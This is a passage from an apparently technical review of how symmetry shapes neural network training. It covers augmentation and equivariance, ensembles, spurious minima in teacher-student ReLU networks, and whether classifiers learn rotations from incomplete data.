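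The group of input transformations under which training is equivariant depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser. The network itself has none of the symmetries described here. For a fully connected network whose first-layer weights are drawn independently from one distribution, gradient descent is equivariant under any reordering of the inputs. If that distribution is symmetric about zero, the group also includes flipping the sign of any input. If it is also Gaussian, the group includes every rotation of the input vector.

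The optimiser matters because some optimisers favour particular directions. Adam, a popular one, rescales the step for each weight separately, and its first step has almost the same size for every weight with a non-zero slope. For two weights with slopes (1, 0), that step is proportional to (1, 0). Rotating the slopes by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), but the step becomes proportional to (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long, so Adam is not equivariant under general rotations. It is equivariant under quarter turns of a picture, because these only move pixels and weights to new positions.

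Symmetry also limits what an algorithm can learn. A symmetric algorithm learns every transformed version of a target function as well as it learns the original, so it cannot learn the original if the whole family is too varied to learn. Abbe and Boix-Adserà give the example of adding up *d* inputs, each +1 or −1, and taking the remainder after division by 8. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights cannot learn this function from noisy examples by stochastic gradient descent in a number of steps polynomial in *d*. A network with the function built into its starting weights could compute it from the start, but its training would not be symmetric.

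### What the experiments found

Gerken and Kessel first tested their theorem on a 5×5 Ising model, the grid of up-or-down sites described earlier, whose energy does not change under quarter turns. They expanded 128 configurations to 512 by rotation and trained ensembles of 100 to 10,000 fully connected networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 to 2,048 neurons. They measured asymmetry by the standard deviation of the predicted energy over the four rotations, as a percentage of a typical energy.

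The hardest test used grids far outside the training data, with random values (standard deviation 20) at the sites instead of +1 and −1. Individual networks had an asymmetry of 82%, while large ensembles of wide networks had about 0.8%. The infinite-width formula, which can be computed exactly for this small problem, gave an asymmetry consistent with rounding error.

They then trained convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, with 4, 8 or 16 equally spaced rotations of each picture. The test pictures were MNIST digits, which the networks had not been trained on. The table gives the average number of rotated versions, including the original, that got the same prediction as the original. The canonicalised model uses a second network to rotate each picture to a standard orientation before classifying it.

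| Method | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and an ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Augmentation only | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Equivariant architecture | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Canonicalised model | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

The ensemble matches the equivariant architecture for 8 and 16 rotations, partly because the architecture is only approximately equivariant in those cases. Turning a picture by 45° or 22.5° requires blending neighbouring pixels, which alters the picture slightly. Quarter turns need no blending, so the architecture is exactly equivariant for them, while the ensemble is still only approximately equivariant.

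The third test used microscope images of colorectal tissue, where the orientation of a slide has no meaning. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to sort 224×224-pixel images into nine classes, and individual networks reached about 96% accuracy on held-out images. To test invariance far from the training data, they generated artificial patterns that an untrained ensemble classified with high confidence. On these patterns, an ensemble of five was more invariant than its typical members, and the improvement was larger for an ensemble of 20.

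Finally, they had the networks predict the cross product of two vectors in space, a task where the output must rotate with the input. The ensembles were about ten times as equivariant as their members, measured by the mean squared difference between predictions after undoing the rotations.

### The cost of finite ensembles and continuous groups

The average over infinitely many networks is exactly symmetric, but a real ensemble has a finite number M of networks. Suppose a member's outputs for a picture and its rotated version differ by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. If the members are independent, the difference for the ensemble has a standard deviation of 0.2/√M, which is 0.089 for 5 members, 0.02 for 100 and 0.002 for 10,000. The squared equivariance error falls in proportion to 1/M. The Ising result fits this rule well, since 82% divided by √10,000 is 0.82%.

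Gerken and Kessel also give a guarantee for a single input. If the outputs of infinitely wide members have variance Σ, the ensemble is within δ of the infinite average with probability 1 − ε as long as

M > −(2Σ/δ²) ln(√π ε)

With Σ = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 807 members. This is somewhat more than needed, since a direct calculation from the normal distribution gives 664. Halving δ quadruples both numbers.

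An ensemble therefore takes a lot of computation if symmetry is the only goal. Orbit averaging over the quarter turns needs only one trained network, run four times. An ensemble makes more sense for someone who already wants one for its uncertainty estimates, because the only extra step needed for symmetry is augmenting the training data.

For continuous groups, some error remains however many networks the ensemble has. If the training data contain only *k* equally spaced rotations, even the average over infinitely many networks is exactly symmetric only under those *k*. Gerken and Kessel prove that for any other rotation the error is at most a constant times ε, where ε now stands for the largest distance from any rotation to the nearest one in the training data. For points in a plane, ε is 2 sin(90°/k), which is 0.77 for 4 rotations and 0.20 for 16. The guarantee is weaker for pictures,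 because even a small turn can completely change fine detail. In the FashionMNIST experiment with 16 rotations, over 90% of randomly chosen rotations still left the ensemble's prediction unchanged.

Drawing a new random rotation at every training step avoids this error in principle, because the theorem of Nordenfors and Flinth then applies to the whole continuous group. But the theorem's conditions are easier to meet for vectors in space than for images, because neither a pixel grid nor a square filter can be rotated exactly by an angle such as 30°.

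### One network under augmentation

Most users train only one network, and a symmetric distribution over trained networks doesn't guarantee that any single network is symmetric. Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023), in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, compare two ways of training the same architecture. One uses augmented data and leaves the weights free, while the other restricts the weights to the set E of equivariant weights, such as filters that look the same after a quarter turn.

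They prove that, at any point in E, gradient descent takes the same direction in both cases. This requires orthonormal coordinates for the weights and a geometric condition on the architecture, which holds whenever rotating permitted weights gives permitted weights. A free network that starts in E therefore stays there, much as Palais's argument predicts. Augmentation neither adds nor removes critical points in E.

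A random start is almost never in E, so it also matters whether E attracts nearby weights. Write the weights as X + Y, where X is the nearest point in E and Y is the departure from it. While Y is small, it approximately follows

dY/dt = −HY

where H contains the curvatures of the augmented loss in the directions that lead out of E. If all these curvatures are positive, Y shrinks and the network becomes more symmetric. If one is negative, Y grows in that direction. Nordenfors and colleagues construct examples where a point in E is a stable minimum for the restricted network but unstable for the free one. The reverse cannot happen to a strict minimum. The equal split in the thermometer model with q = 1/2 is unstable in the same way, so augmentation does not guarantee that E is an attractor.

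In one experiment, 90 restricted networks were trained on MNIST for 250 epochs (passes through the data), then their weights were freed and training continued with augmentation. The 30 networks that met the conditions of the theorem stayed close to E. The other 60 drifted away, of which 30 had skewed filters and 30 had suitable filters but non-orthonormal coordinates.

Adding a penalty can turn E into an attractor. In *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) add a term to the loss, (γ/2)‖Y‖², that penalises only the departure from symmetry. The equation becomes dY/dt = −(H + γ)Y, so a large enough γ outweighs any negative curvature. They prove that if the curvature has a lower limit and does not change too abruptly, then for every starting distance from E, some γ makes Y decay exponentially to zero.

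The penalty strength needed depends on how far from E training starts, because a penalty that works near E may be too weak further out. In the thermometer model, the curvature at the equal split was −0.075 in the unstable direction, so γ = 0.08 turns the saddle into a minimum. But the loss there is still 0.140, while the lopsided solution with weights 0.975 and 0 now has a loss of about 0.118. A run that starts near the lopsided solution will tend to stay there.

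Nordenfors and Flinth tested penalty strengths γ of 0.0001, 0.01, 1 and 100 on small convolutional networks, with 30 runs for each. With γ = 1, the networks trained on augmented data stayed close to E, while those trained without augmentation drifted considerably. Without augmentation, the gradient can point out of E even at a perfectly symmetric point, so the penalty has to counteract it constantly. With γ = 0.0001, the networks trained on augmented data drifted too.

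Computing the penalty requires knowing E, and anyone who knows E could build an equivariant architecture instead. Nordenfors and Flinth suggest that a well-chosen penalty might let a network get around poor minima within E by passing through asymmetric weights, but they leave this to future work.

### Bayesian networks as a cheaper ensemble

A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights, typically a mean and a spread for each one. To make a prediction, it draws several sets of weights from this distribution and averages their outputs, so one training run can supply as many networks as needed. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) proves that if the distribution over weights starts out symmetric, gradient descent on fully augmented data keeps it symmetric, and the average over all possible draws is equivariant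 here too. The proof also requires a symmetric prior, which is the distribution that training penalises the network for moving away from.

With T draws, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the same rule as for ensembles. In the experiments, it fell roughly as T^−0.45 to T^−0.66, depending on the amount of training data, where the theory predicts T^−0.5. Each extra draw requires only one more run of the trained network, while an extra ensemble member requires a new training run.

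Random starting values do not give a symmetric distribution, so Dong and colleagues tested three ways of imposing one. The most successful, orbit expansion, first trains a network with a quarter of the usual number of filters, then fills a full-sized network with rotated copies of them. They trained for 500 epochs on 5,000 FashionMNIST pictures in all four orientations. They then measured how often the prediction for a rotated picture agreed with the most common prediction among its four versions. Ordinary augmented training gave 92.7% agreement and 79.0% accuracy. Orbit expansion after 100 epochs raised these to 96.8% and 80.0%. Averaging each filter's distribution over the four rotations after 100 epochs gave 94.6% agreement but lowered accuracy to 78.0%.

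These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, imposing the symmetry earlier made the final network less symmetric. Dong and colleagues argue that this happens because AdamW rescales each weight's step separately, which breaks the symmetry of the updates. This explanation seems incomplete, because quarter turns only move weights to new positions, and the rescaling moves with them. Another possible cause is the randomness of the training batches and weight draws, which pushes the distribution slightly off the symmetric set at each step. AdamW can enlarge these pushes when the gradients are small.

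## A network trained to copy a symmetric network

Training on symmetric data can leave a single network asymmetric even when the network can represent a perfect symmetric solution. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which a fixed network, the teacher, labels the data, and gradient descent trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the labels. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used a teacher that treats all its inputs alike and a student that could copy it exactly. The data are perfectly symmetric and cover every possible input, and only a perfect copy has zero loss. These conditions rule out all of the five routes to asymmetry listed earlier except the spurious minimum.

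An input *x* consists of *d* numbers, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of them and applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), which replaces negative values by zero. The teacher has one neuron per coordinate, and the student has *k* neurons with weight vectors w₁, …, w_k:

t(x) = max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, x_d)

f(x) = max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, w_k·x)

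The loss is half the expected squared difference:

L(W) = ½ E[(f(x) − t(x))²]

Here W is the table of the student's weights, with one row per neuron and one column per coordinate. The average over all Gaussian inputs has an exact formula, so Safran and Shamir could train on it directly, as if they had unlimited data.

### The symmetries of the loss

Reordering the rows of W is a weight symmetry, because *f* is a sum over the neurons. Reordering the columns usually does change *f*, since the new student gives *x* the output that the old one gave to a reordered *x*. But the teacher gives both inputs the same label, and both are equally likely, so the expected error stays the same. Therefore

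L(PWQ) = L(W)

for all permutation matrices P and Q, which reorder the rows and the columns. As Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, point out, the argument does not need the Gaussian's rotational symmetry. Any distribution that reordering the coordinates leaves unchanged will do.

When *k* and *d* are both 6, there are 720 row orders and 720 column orders, which makes 518,400 symmetries. The distribution of the random starting weights is symmetric too, because each weight is drawn independently from the same Gaussian. If a trained student treats the coordinates differently, the symmetry breaking is spontaneous.

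### How often training got stuck

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of teacher and student size up to 20 neurons. They found no spurious minima when the teacher had five neurons or fewer. The table shows the results for larger teachers.

| Teacher neurons | Stuck, equal-sized student | Average loss when stuck | Stuck, one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 | none |
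| 7 | 5.5% | 0.023 | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 21.8% | 0.020 | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 | 0.1% |
| 11 | 45.5% | 0.022 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.021 | 0.3% |
| 13 | 73.0% | 0.022 | 1.5% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 0.023 | 5.5% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.024 | 10.1% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 0.027 | 18.0% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 0.027 | 20.9% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 0.029 | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 0.031 | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 0.033 | not tested |

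A computer can only show that the slope at a point is nearly zero, so Safran and Shamir proved that a true minimum lies close to each point they counted. Their software computed bounds, free of rounding errors, on the slope, the curvature and the rate at which the curvature changes. These bounds show that the loss is higher everywhere on a tiny sphere around the point than at its center. The lowest point inside the sphere must then be a local minimum, and its loss is too high for a perfect copy.

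The stuck students still approximate the teacher well. At size 20, their mean squared error is about 0.066, or 1% of the variance of the teacher's output. Spurious minima also don't require a perfectly symmetric teacher. Safran and Shamir prove that when the inputs have many more coordinates than the teacher has neurons, nearly all teachers with random weights produce them too.

### A minimum that singles out one coordinate

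At size 6, three of the 1,000 runs got stuck, all at the same minimum up to reordering. Its weights are:

| Neuron | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6015 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 |
| 2 | 0.3080 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
| 3 | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
| 4 | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
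| 5 | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 |
| 6 | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 |

The teacher's weights are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Neurons 2 to 6 nearly copy their counterparts in the teacher, but neuron 1 has the wrong sign on its own coordinate.

Comparing two inputs shows that the function itself, and not just the weights, has lost the symmetry. For (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the student's output is the sum of the positive weights in the first column, 5 × 0.3080 = 1.54. For (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), it is the sum of the positive weights in the second column, 0.2245 + 0.9867 = 1.21. The second input is a reordering of the first, so an invariant function would give the same output for both, as the teacher does (it outputs 1). Because *f* is continuous, the gap persists for all inputs close enough to these two, and Gaussian inputs land there with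 positive probability. The asymmetry therefore appears on the training distribution, whereas the lopsided thermometer model looked symmetric on all its training data.

The exact formula also gives a squared equivariance error of 0.076, averaged over all inputs and all 720 reorderings of the coordinates. Orbit averaging would reduce the loss from 0.025 to 0.006, but the averaged function needs 36 neurons instead of six, so the student cannot represent it.

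### Least symmetry breaking

The stuck student has lost only part of the teacher's symmetry. The teacher's weights stay the same when the neurons and the coordinates are reordered in the same way, so their isotropy group has 720 elements. The student's weights stay the same under the 120 of these reorderings that leave the first coordinate and the first neuron in place. There are 518,400 ways to reorder the neurons and coordinates independently, so the student's orbit contains 518,400/120 = 4,320 weight tables. They represent only six different functions, one for each coordinate that could be singled out, and each function appears with its neurons in 720 different orders.

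No isotropy group lies strictly between these two, because any group of reorderings that contains the 120 and at least one more must contain all 720. Arjevani and Field found that spurious minima typically keep a part of the teacher's symmetry that is maximal in this sense, or at least large, which they call the principle of least symmetry breaking. The remaining symmetry makes the minima much easier to study, because a weight table that singles out one coordinate contains only five different numbers, whatever the value of *d*.

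The experiments tested the principle with stochastic gradient descent at size 20, using 100 runs per setting and 1,000 fresh inputs per step. They did not check whether the end points were minima. With Gaussian inputs, all the end points had the predicted kind of pattern. The patterns also appeared with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and with two other activation functions in place of ReLU. When half of the teacher's neurons had weight 2 instead of 1, the end points had less symmetry, in line with the teacher's reduced symmetry.

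The patterns faded as Arjevani and Field shifted the range of the uniformly distributed inputs from [−1, 1] towards [0, 2]. Reordering the coordinates still leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the loss keeps all its symmetries. One likely reason is that positive inputs make the task too easy. The teacher then just adds up the coordinates, and any student whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1 in each column computes the same function. Most such weight tables have no symmetry, although the function they compute is fully symmetric. A small isotropy group therefore does not show that the function is asymmetric, though a large one of the kind described here guarantees that the function is largely symmetric.

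### Why nearby critical points keep some symmetry

In 2019 Arjevani and Field had no proof of why the minima are so symmetric. Arjevani later gave a partial explanation, which the hill with four hollows illustrates:

h(x, y) = x⁴ + x²y² + y⁴ − 2x² − 2y²

This function has four saddles, at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), where h = −1, in addition to the hilltop (h = 0) and the four minima (h = −4/3). Like each minimum, each saddle keeps only two of the eight symmetries.

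Now draw circles around the hilltop and find the points where the slope of *h* points straight towards or away from the centre. These are the points where

y ∂h/∂x = x ∂h/∂y

For this function the equation simplifies to 2xy(x² − y²) = 0. Its solutions are the two axes and the two diagonals, which form eight arcs leading away from the hilltop. The slope is zero at every critical point, so every critical point satisfies the equation and lies on one of these lines. Each line is a mirror line of *h*, so every critical point keeps at least one reflection, although it loses most of the hilltop's symmetry.

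Arjevani proves that smooth functions with various permutation symmetries generically behave in a similar way. This excludes exceptional functions such as x² + y², where every point satisfies the equation. A finite number of arcs leave a symmetric critical point. An arc connects it to any other critical point close enough to it, and that other point is at least as symmetric as the arc. For a function of *d* interchangeable variables, the variables form at most two groups along each arc, and those in the same group have equal values. For weight tables like the student's, the possible patterns include the one that singles out one coordinate.

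The theorem does not determine which of these points are minima or how often training reaches them. At the teacher's own weights, where the ReLU loss is not fully smooth, it applies only with restrictions. An arc can keep all the symmetry of its starting point, so a spurious minimum may be fully symmetric.

### Why the loss shrinks as the network grows

In *Symmetry & Critical Points for a Model Shallow Neural Network* (2021), Arjevani and Field prove that the loss at minima that single out one coordinate is approximately

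(½ − 2/π²)/d ≈ 0.297/d

for large *d*. A rough calculation shows where the constant comes from. Call the singled-out coordinate x_d. As *d* grows, the other neurons approach exact copies of the teacher's, while the last one approaches max(0, −x_d) instead of max(0, x_d). Since max(0, x_d) − max(0, −x_d) = x_d, the student's output is too low by x_d.

The other neurons compensate with a weight of about 2/d each on x_d. On a typical input, about half of them are active, meaning that their weighted sums are positive. Together they add (d/2)(2/d)x_d = x_d, which cancels the error on average. But the number of active neurons, N, varies between inputs, which leaves an error of (2N/d − 1)x_d. The variance of N is about d/4, so the mean squared error is 1/d and the loss is 1/(2d).

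The student can remove part of this error too. When N is high, the sum of the other coordinates also tends to be high, and it accounts for a fraction 2/π of the variance of N. Small extra weights let the student use this sum, but only with one coefficient when x_d is positive and another when it is negative. The sign of x_d accounts for a fraction 2/π of its variance. The correction therefore removes (2/π)² of the squared error, and the loss becomes

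½(1 − 4/π²)/d = (½ − 2/π²)/d

This confirms the constant, but the formula is only a rough guide for small networks. At d = 6, it gives a loss of 0.050, twice the true value.

The asymmetry also shrinks on average, but it remains for some inputs. In a large student, an input of 1 on the singled-out coordinate and 0 elsewhere activates all the neurons that carry the weight 2/d, so the output is close to 2. Moving the 1 to any other coordinate gives an output close to 1. Such inputs are extremely rare among Gaussian data in many dimensions, so this difference adds almost nothing to the average error.

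The average loss in the table nevertheless rises from size 12 onwards, because the runs end at different kinds of minima. In *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Arjevani and Field show that minima that single out two or three coordinates have about two or three times the loss of those that single out one. There are also more of them. With 20 coordinates, there are 20 ways to single out one, 190 to single out two and 1,140 to single out three. More runs may therefore end at these higher-loss minima as the network grows.

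At other spurious minima, all or most of the neurons have the wrong sign, and the loss approaches ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.182 instead of zero. Training from the usual random starts does not seem to reach these minima, and the reason is unknown.

### How extra neurons help

With two or more extra neurons, Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima in students of any size they tested (up to 20 neurons). One way an extra neuron can help is by allowing an existing neuron with weights *w* to be split in two. If the two parts have weights *cw* and (1 − c)*w*, with *c* between 0 and 1, together they compute exactly what the original neuron computed. The parts can then move in opposite directions, to *cw + u* and (1 − c)*w − u*. Since max(0, a) + max(0, b) is never less than max(0, a + b), this never lowers the output, and for small *u* it raises it only near the boundary where the original neuron switches on.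 If the student's output is too low there on average, the loss falls, so a minimum of the smaller network may not be a minimum of the larger one.

Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, calculated how many extra neurons different minima require. They followed each type of critical point as the student grew and checked whether all the curvatures remained positive. For the minimum that singles out one coordinate, one extra neuron is not enough. The loss falls slightly, from about 0.297/d to 0.267/d, but the point is still a minimum when *d* is 8 or more. This fits the experiments, where the smallest teacher to trap a student with one extra neuron had size 8. With two extra neurons, the point becomes a saddle with at least d − 2 independent directions of descent. (The paper prints the constants as 2.97 and 2.67, but its own formula, ½ − 2/π²,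 gives 0.297, so the decimal point has evidently slipped.)

The directions of descent break the symmetry further by raising some weights and lowering others among the d − 1 coordinates that the student still treats alike. To reach the fully symmetric solution, training must first make the student less symmetric. Gradient descent cannot do this from an exactly symmetric start, because it preserves that symmetry.

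Two extra neurons may not be enough for larger teachers. With one extra neuron, the failure rate rose from 0.1% at size 8 to 49.1% at size 19. Arjevani and Field also note that minima singling out more than one coordinate may remain after two neurons are added, though no such case has appeared in the experiments.

### Equivariant networks can get stuck too

Building in the symmetry does not remove spurious minima either. Suppose each of the student's *d* neurons must have weight *a* on its own coordinate and weight *b* on all the others. Reordering the coordinates then only reorders the neurons, so the output is invariant for any *a* and *b*. The perfect solution is a = 1 and b = 0. The 2021 analysis of families of minima shows that the unconstrained student also has a spurious minimum near a = −1 + 2/d and b = 2/d. Because this symmetric point is a minimum among all weight tables, it is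 also a minimum among the symmetric ones, so training the two-weight network can get stuck there.

A model at this symmetric minimum copies the teacher much less accurately than models at the asymmetric minima. At d = 100, its loss is about 0.14, compared with roughly 0.003 at the minimum that singles out one coordinate.

For large *d*, adding one neuron turns this point into a saddle for the unconstrained student, which could then escape. But all *d* − 1 descent directions break the symmetry, and the curvature along them is only about −0.0075. An invariant student with one extra neuron cannot move in those directions, so it remains stuck at this point.

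Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, studied such obstacles in a broader class of networks whose hidden neurons change places when the input is transformed. They prove that, under certain conditions, the weight symmetries of the larger unconstrained network can prevent an equivariant network from learning the best solution. In their experiments, lifting the equivariance constraint sometimes solved the problem. Training then found weights that were again equivariant, but with the group acting differently on the hidden neurons. The original constraint suited the inputs and outputs but not the hidden layer.

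### Deeper and larger networks

Practical networks have more layers than the student, and they learn from finite data that doesn't come from a small teacher network. When Arjevani and Field trained students with several hidden layers of 20 neurons, they saw the symmetric patterns only in the layers nearest the input. They considered it unclear how well the principle applied to realistic cases, such as convolutional networks trained on photographs.

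*Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, a position paper by Ziyin, Xu, Poggio and colleagues (2025), makes the much broader proposal that networks learn in stages because training breaks and restores weight symmetries. For example, one neuron could replace two hidden neurons with identical incoming weights, so breaking the symmetry between them increases the network's capacity and restoring it reduces that capacity. The hypothesis is meant to unify many separate results, and the student experiments test only a small part of it.

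More recent work suggests that weight symmetries cannot explain everything. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) studied the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, at trained networks. Its eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss. In many kinds of network, most eigenvalues cluster near zero and a few are much larger. Arjevani explains this pattern by comparing the network with a slightly modified version whose Hessian is more symmetric. Symmetry makes many of the modified version's eigenvalues equal, and undoing the modification splits them into clusters and outliers.

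In one example, a three-layer network learns to tell apart two overlapping clouds of points. If the network's last layer has no constant term, the Hessian has 16 symmetries, which force its non-zero curvatures into equal pairs. Restoring the constant splits the leading pair into the two outliers seen in experiments. With 15 clouds, 14 equal curvatures split into 14 outliers, which helps explain why the number of outliers tends to grow with the number of classes.

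In the two-cloud example, the weights generally have no symmetry, meaning that every nontrivial reordering or rescaling of the hidden neurons changes them. The Hessian's symmetries come from the data, combined with symmetries of the network's derivatives at those weights. The same is true when a three-layer student learns from the teacher that treats all coordinates alike. The missing patterns in the deeper students' weights are therefore only weak evidence that those students had lost the symmetry of the data.

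The detailed analysis covers three-layer ReLU networks, and Arjevani only sketches how it would extend to convolutional networks and transformers. Symmetric curvatures do not guarantee symmetric outputs, so researchers have to test a large network on original and transformed inputs to see whether it treats them alike.

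## Image classifiers and the rotations they have not seen

Real image collections often show some objects from every side and others from only a few. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this to how a child turns toys over by hand but sees heavy furniture only upright. If a network could learn from the toys that turning an object does not change what it is, it could also recognise an overturned wardrobe. The paper tests whether standard networks with standard training transfer a symmetry between classes in this way.

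### One digit with a missing rotation

One experiment used the handwritten digits of MNIST, with rotated copies of every picture at equal steps around the full circle. With eight rotations, the steps are 45°. The training data left out the upright copies of one digit, such as the 5, but included its other seven orientations and all eight orientations of the other nine digits. The trained network was then tested on upright 5s. The experiment was repeated with each of the ten digits as the incomplete one.

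The experiments used a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how to combine information from them. All three were about as accurate on new pictures as on the training pictures when the training data covered the orientation. They were much less accurate on the missing orientation, and training for more than 1,000 epochs did not help. Accuracy improved with more rotations at smaller steps, and all three networks succeeded with enough rotations.

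This improvement can happen without transfer from the other digits. A 5 tilted by a few degrees looks almost like an upright 5, so a network that treats similar pictures alike will classify the upright one correctly. With steps of 45°, the nearest 5s in the training data look quite different from an upright one.

The 6 and the 9 are unfair tests, however. When the upright 6s are missing, the training data still contain upside-down 9s, which look much like upright 6s but are labeled 9. This problem affects only two of the ten digits.

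### A formula for the error

Perin and Deny use the neural tangent kernel to explain the failure. This measure of influence between pictures also explained the symmetry of wide ensembles.

Suppose a dataset contains *N* rotations of one picture of a digit A and *N* rotations of one picture of another digit B. The A pictures have the label +1 and the B pictures −1, and all 2*N* pictures are arranged in a circle so that A and B alternate. Suppose also that the kernel value of two pictures depends only on how many places apart they are. Let K be the table of all the kernel values and *y* the list of labels. If one picture is missing from the training data, we can derive the error on that picture in three steps.

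1. A standard identity for this kind of regression gives the error at a missing picture *i* as (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.
2. Because K has the symmetry of the circle, its eigenvectors are waves around the circle. Multiplying K by such a wave returns the same wave times a number λ, with one λ for each frequency.
3. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on are themselves the fastest possible wave, with eigenvalue λ_N. So K⁻¹y is y/λ_N, and each diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is the average of 1/λ over all frequencies.

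The size of the error is therefore

ε = (1/λ_N) / average(1/λ)

The predicted class is correct if ε is below 1, because the output then has the right sign.

The error is small when λ_N and the average of 1/λ are both large. λ_N is large when pictures of the same digit resemble each other more than they resemble the other digit. The average of 1/λ is large when each digit's orbit is sampled densely enough that neighbouring rotations look nearly alike, because many of the λ are then close to zero.

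Perin and Deny illustrate this with two rings of points in space, one ring for each class, and a kernel that shrinks with distance. For rings of radius 1 and the kernel exp(−d²), where *d* is the distance between two points, the formula gives:

| Rotations per class | Distance between rings | Error | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.06 | wrong |
| 8 | 1 | 0.22 | right |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.86 | right, but only just |

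The complete ring affects the prediction only through how similar its points are to the missing point. The calculation does not use the fact that rotating points on the complete ring leaves their labels unchanged.

The orbits of two real digits do not interlock as neatly as the rings, so Perin and Deny averaged the kernel table along its diagonals to give it the symmetry of the circle. They had no prior justification for this step, but the resulting formula tracked the exact kernel error across many pairs of digits. It also agreed qualitatively with trained networks of ordinary width. With 13 examples of each of the ten digits, the theory reproduced the gradual rise in a trained network's accuracy as the number of rotations increased. There was no sudden jump, which one might expect if the network had learned the rotation rule.

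### What convolution adds

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, but whether it transfers shifts from one digit to another depends on its last layer. If that layer has a separate weight for every position, the transfer is not guaranteed, and in the experiments it was poor. If the network instead averages each filter's responses over the whole picture, a shift cannot change the output, as long as pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other. Some of the λ are then exactly zero, so the average of 1/λ is infinite and the error is zero.

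The averaging network also made surprisingly small errors on missing rotations. Its architecture evidently helps with them, although it doesn't enforce rotational symmetry. Perin and Deny speculate that it helps because rotated copies of a digit share small local patterns. When they made the filters non-overlapping, the network misclassified some pairs. Their formula was less accurate for the averaging network than for the others.

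### Can training discover the symmetry?

Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that are not built into their architecture. Their theory supports this for networks whose kernel stays fixed during training. But a real network's kernel changes as the network learns features, and Perin and Deny say they cannot rule out symmetry learning in that case.

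Their finding agrees with earlier evidence from datasets with a few large classes and many small ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, studied changes that affect every class in the same way, such as different lighting or backgrounds. Networks were much less invariant to these changes on the small classes, even when training compensated for the imbalance. Performance improved when they trained a generative model to produce the changes and used it to add variety to the small classes.

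In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) give a partial counterexample from arithmetic. They trained a kernel method to add two numbers *a* and *b* and take the remainder after division by 61. Adding *k* to *a* and subtracting it from *b* leaves the answer unchanged, and so does swapping the two numbers. The 61 pairs with the same answer form a single orbit, so a random half of all pairs includes only part of each orbit.

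The method adjusts its kernel during training. It fits the training pairs, measures which directions in the input affect the fitted output most, gives those directions more weight in the kernel, and repeats. After training on a random half of the pairs, it predicted all the others correctly. The learned weights matched the transformations in the symmetry group, so a kernel that adapts to the data can learn a symmetry from incomplete orbits.

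The method failed when the training set was too symmetric. Tomàs and colleagues trained it on every pair except the 61 doubles, such as (7, 7), and it got all the doubles wrong. This training set stays the same when the two numbers in every pair are swapped, and the method learned only that swap. Swapping the numbers in a double gives the same double, so the swap does not connect it to any training pair. Removing a single random pair from the training set raised the accuracy to 98% with one type of kernel. With another type, they had to remove 200 pairs to reach 91%. Removing pairs together with their swapped partners never helped, because the training set stayed symmetric.

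This does not settle the question for image classifiers. Tomàs and colleagues point out that the symmetry of the addition problem accounts for the entire answer, because it can turn any input into any other with the same label. Two people's handwritten 5s are generally not rotations of each other, so a classifier must also learn what 5s have in common.

Dinh and Deny changed the architecture instead in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026). They trained on digits in five orientations, from −72° to 72° in steps of 36°, and tested on all ten orientations around the circle. They left out the 9s to avoid confusion with the 6s. An ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply outside the training range.

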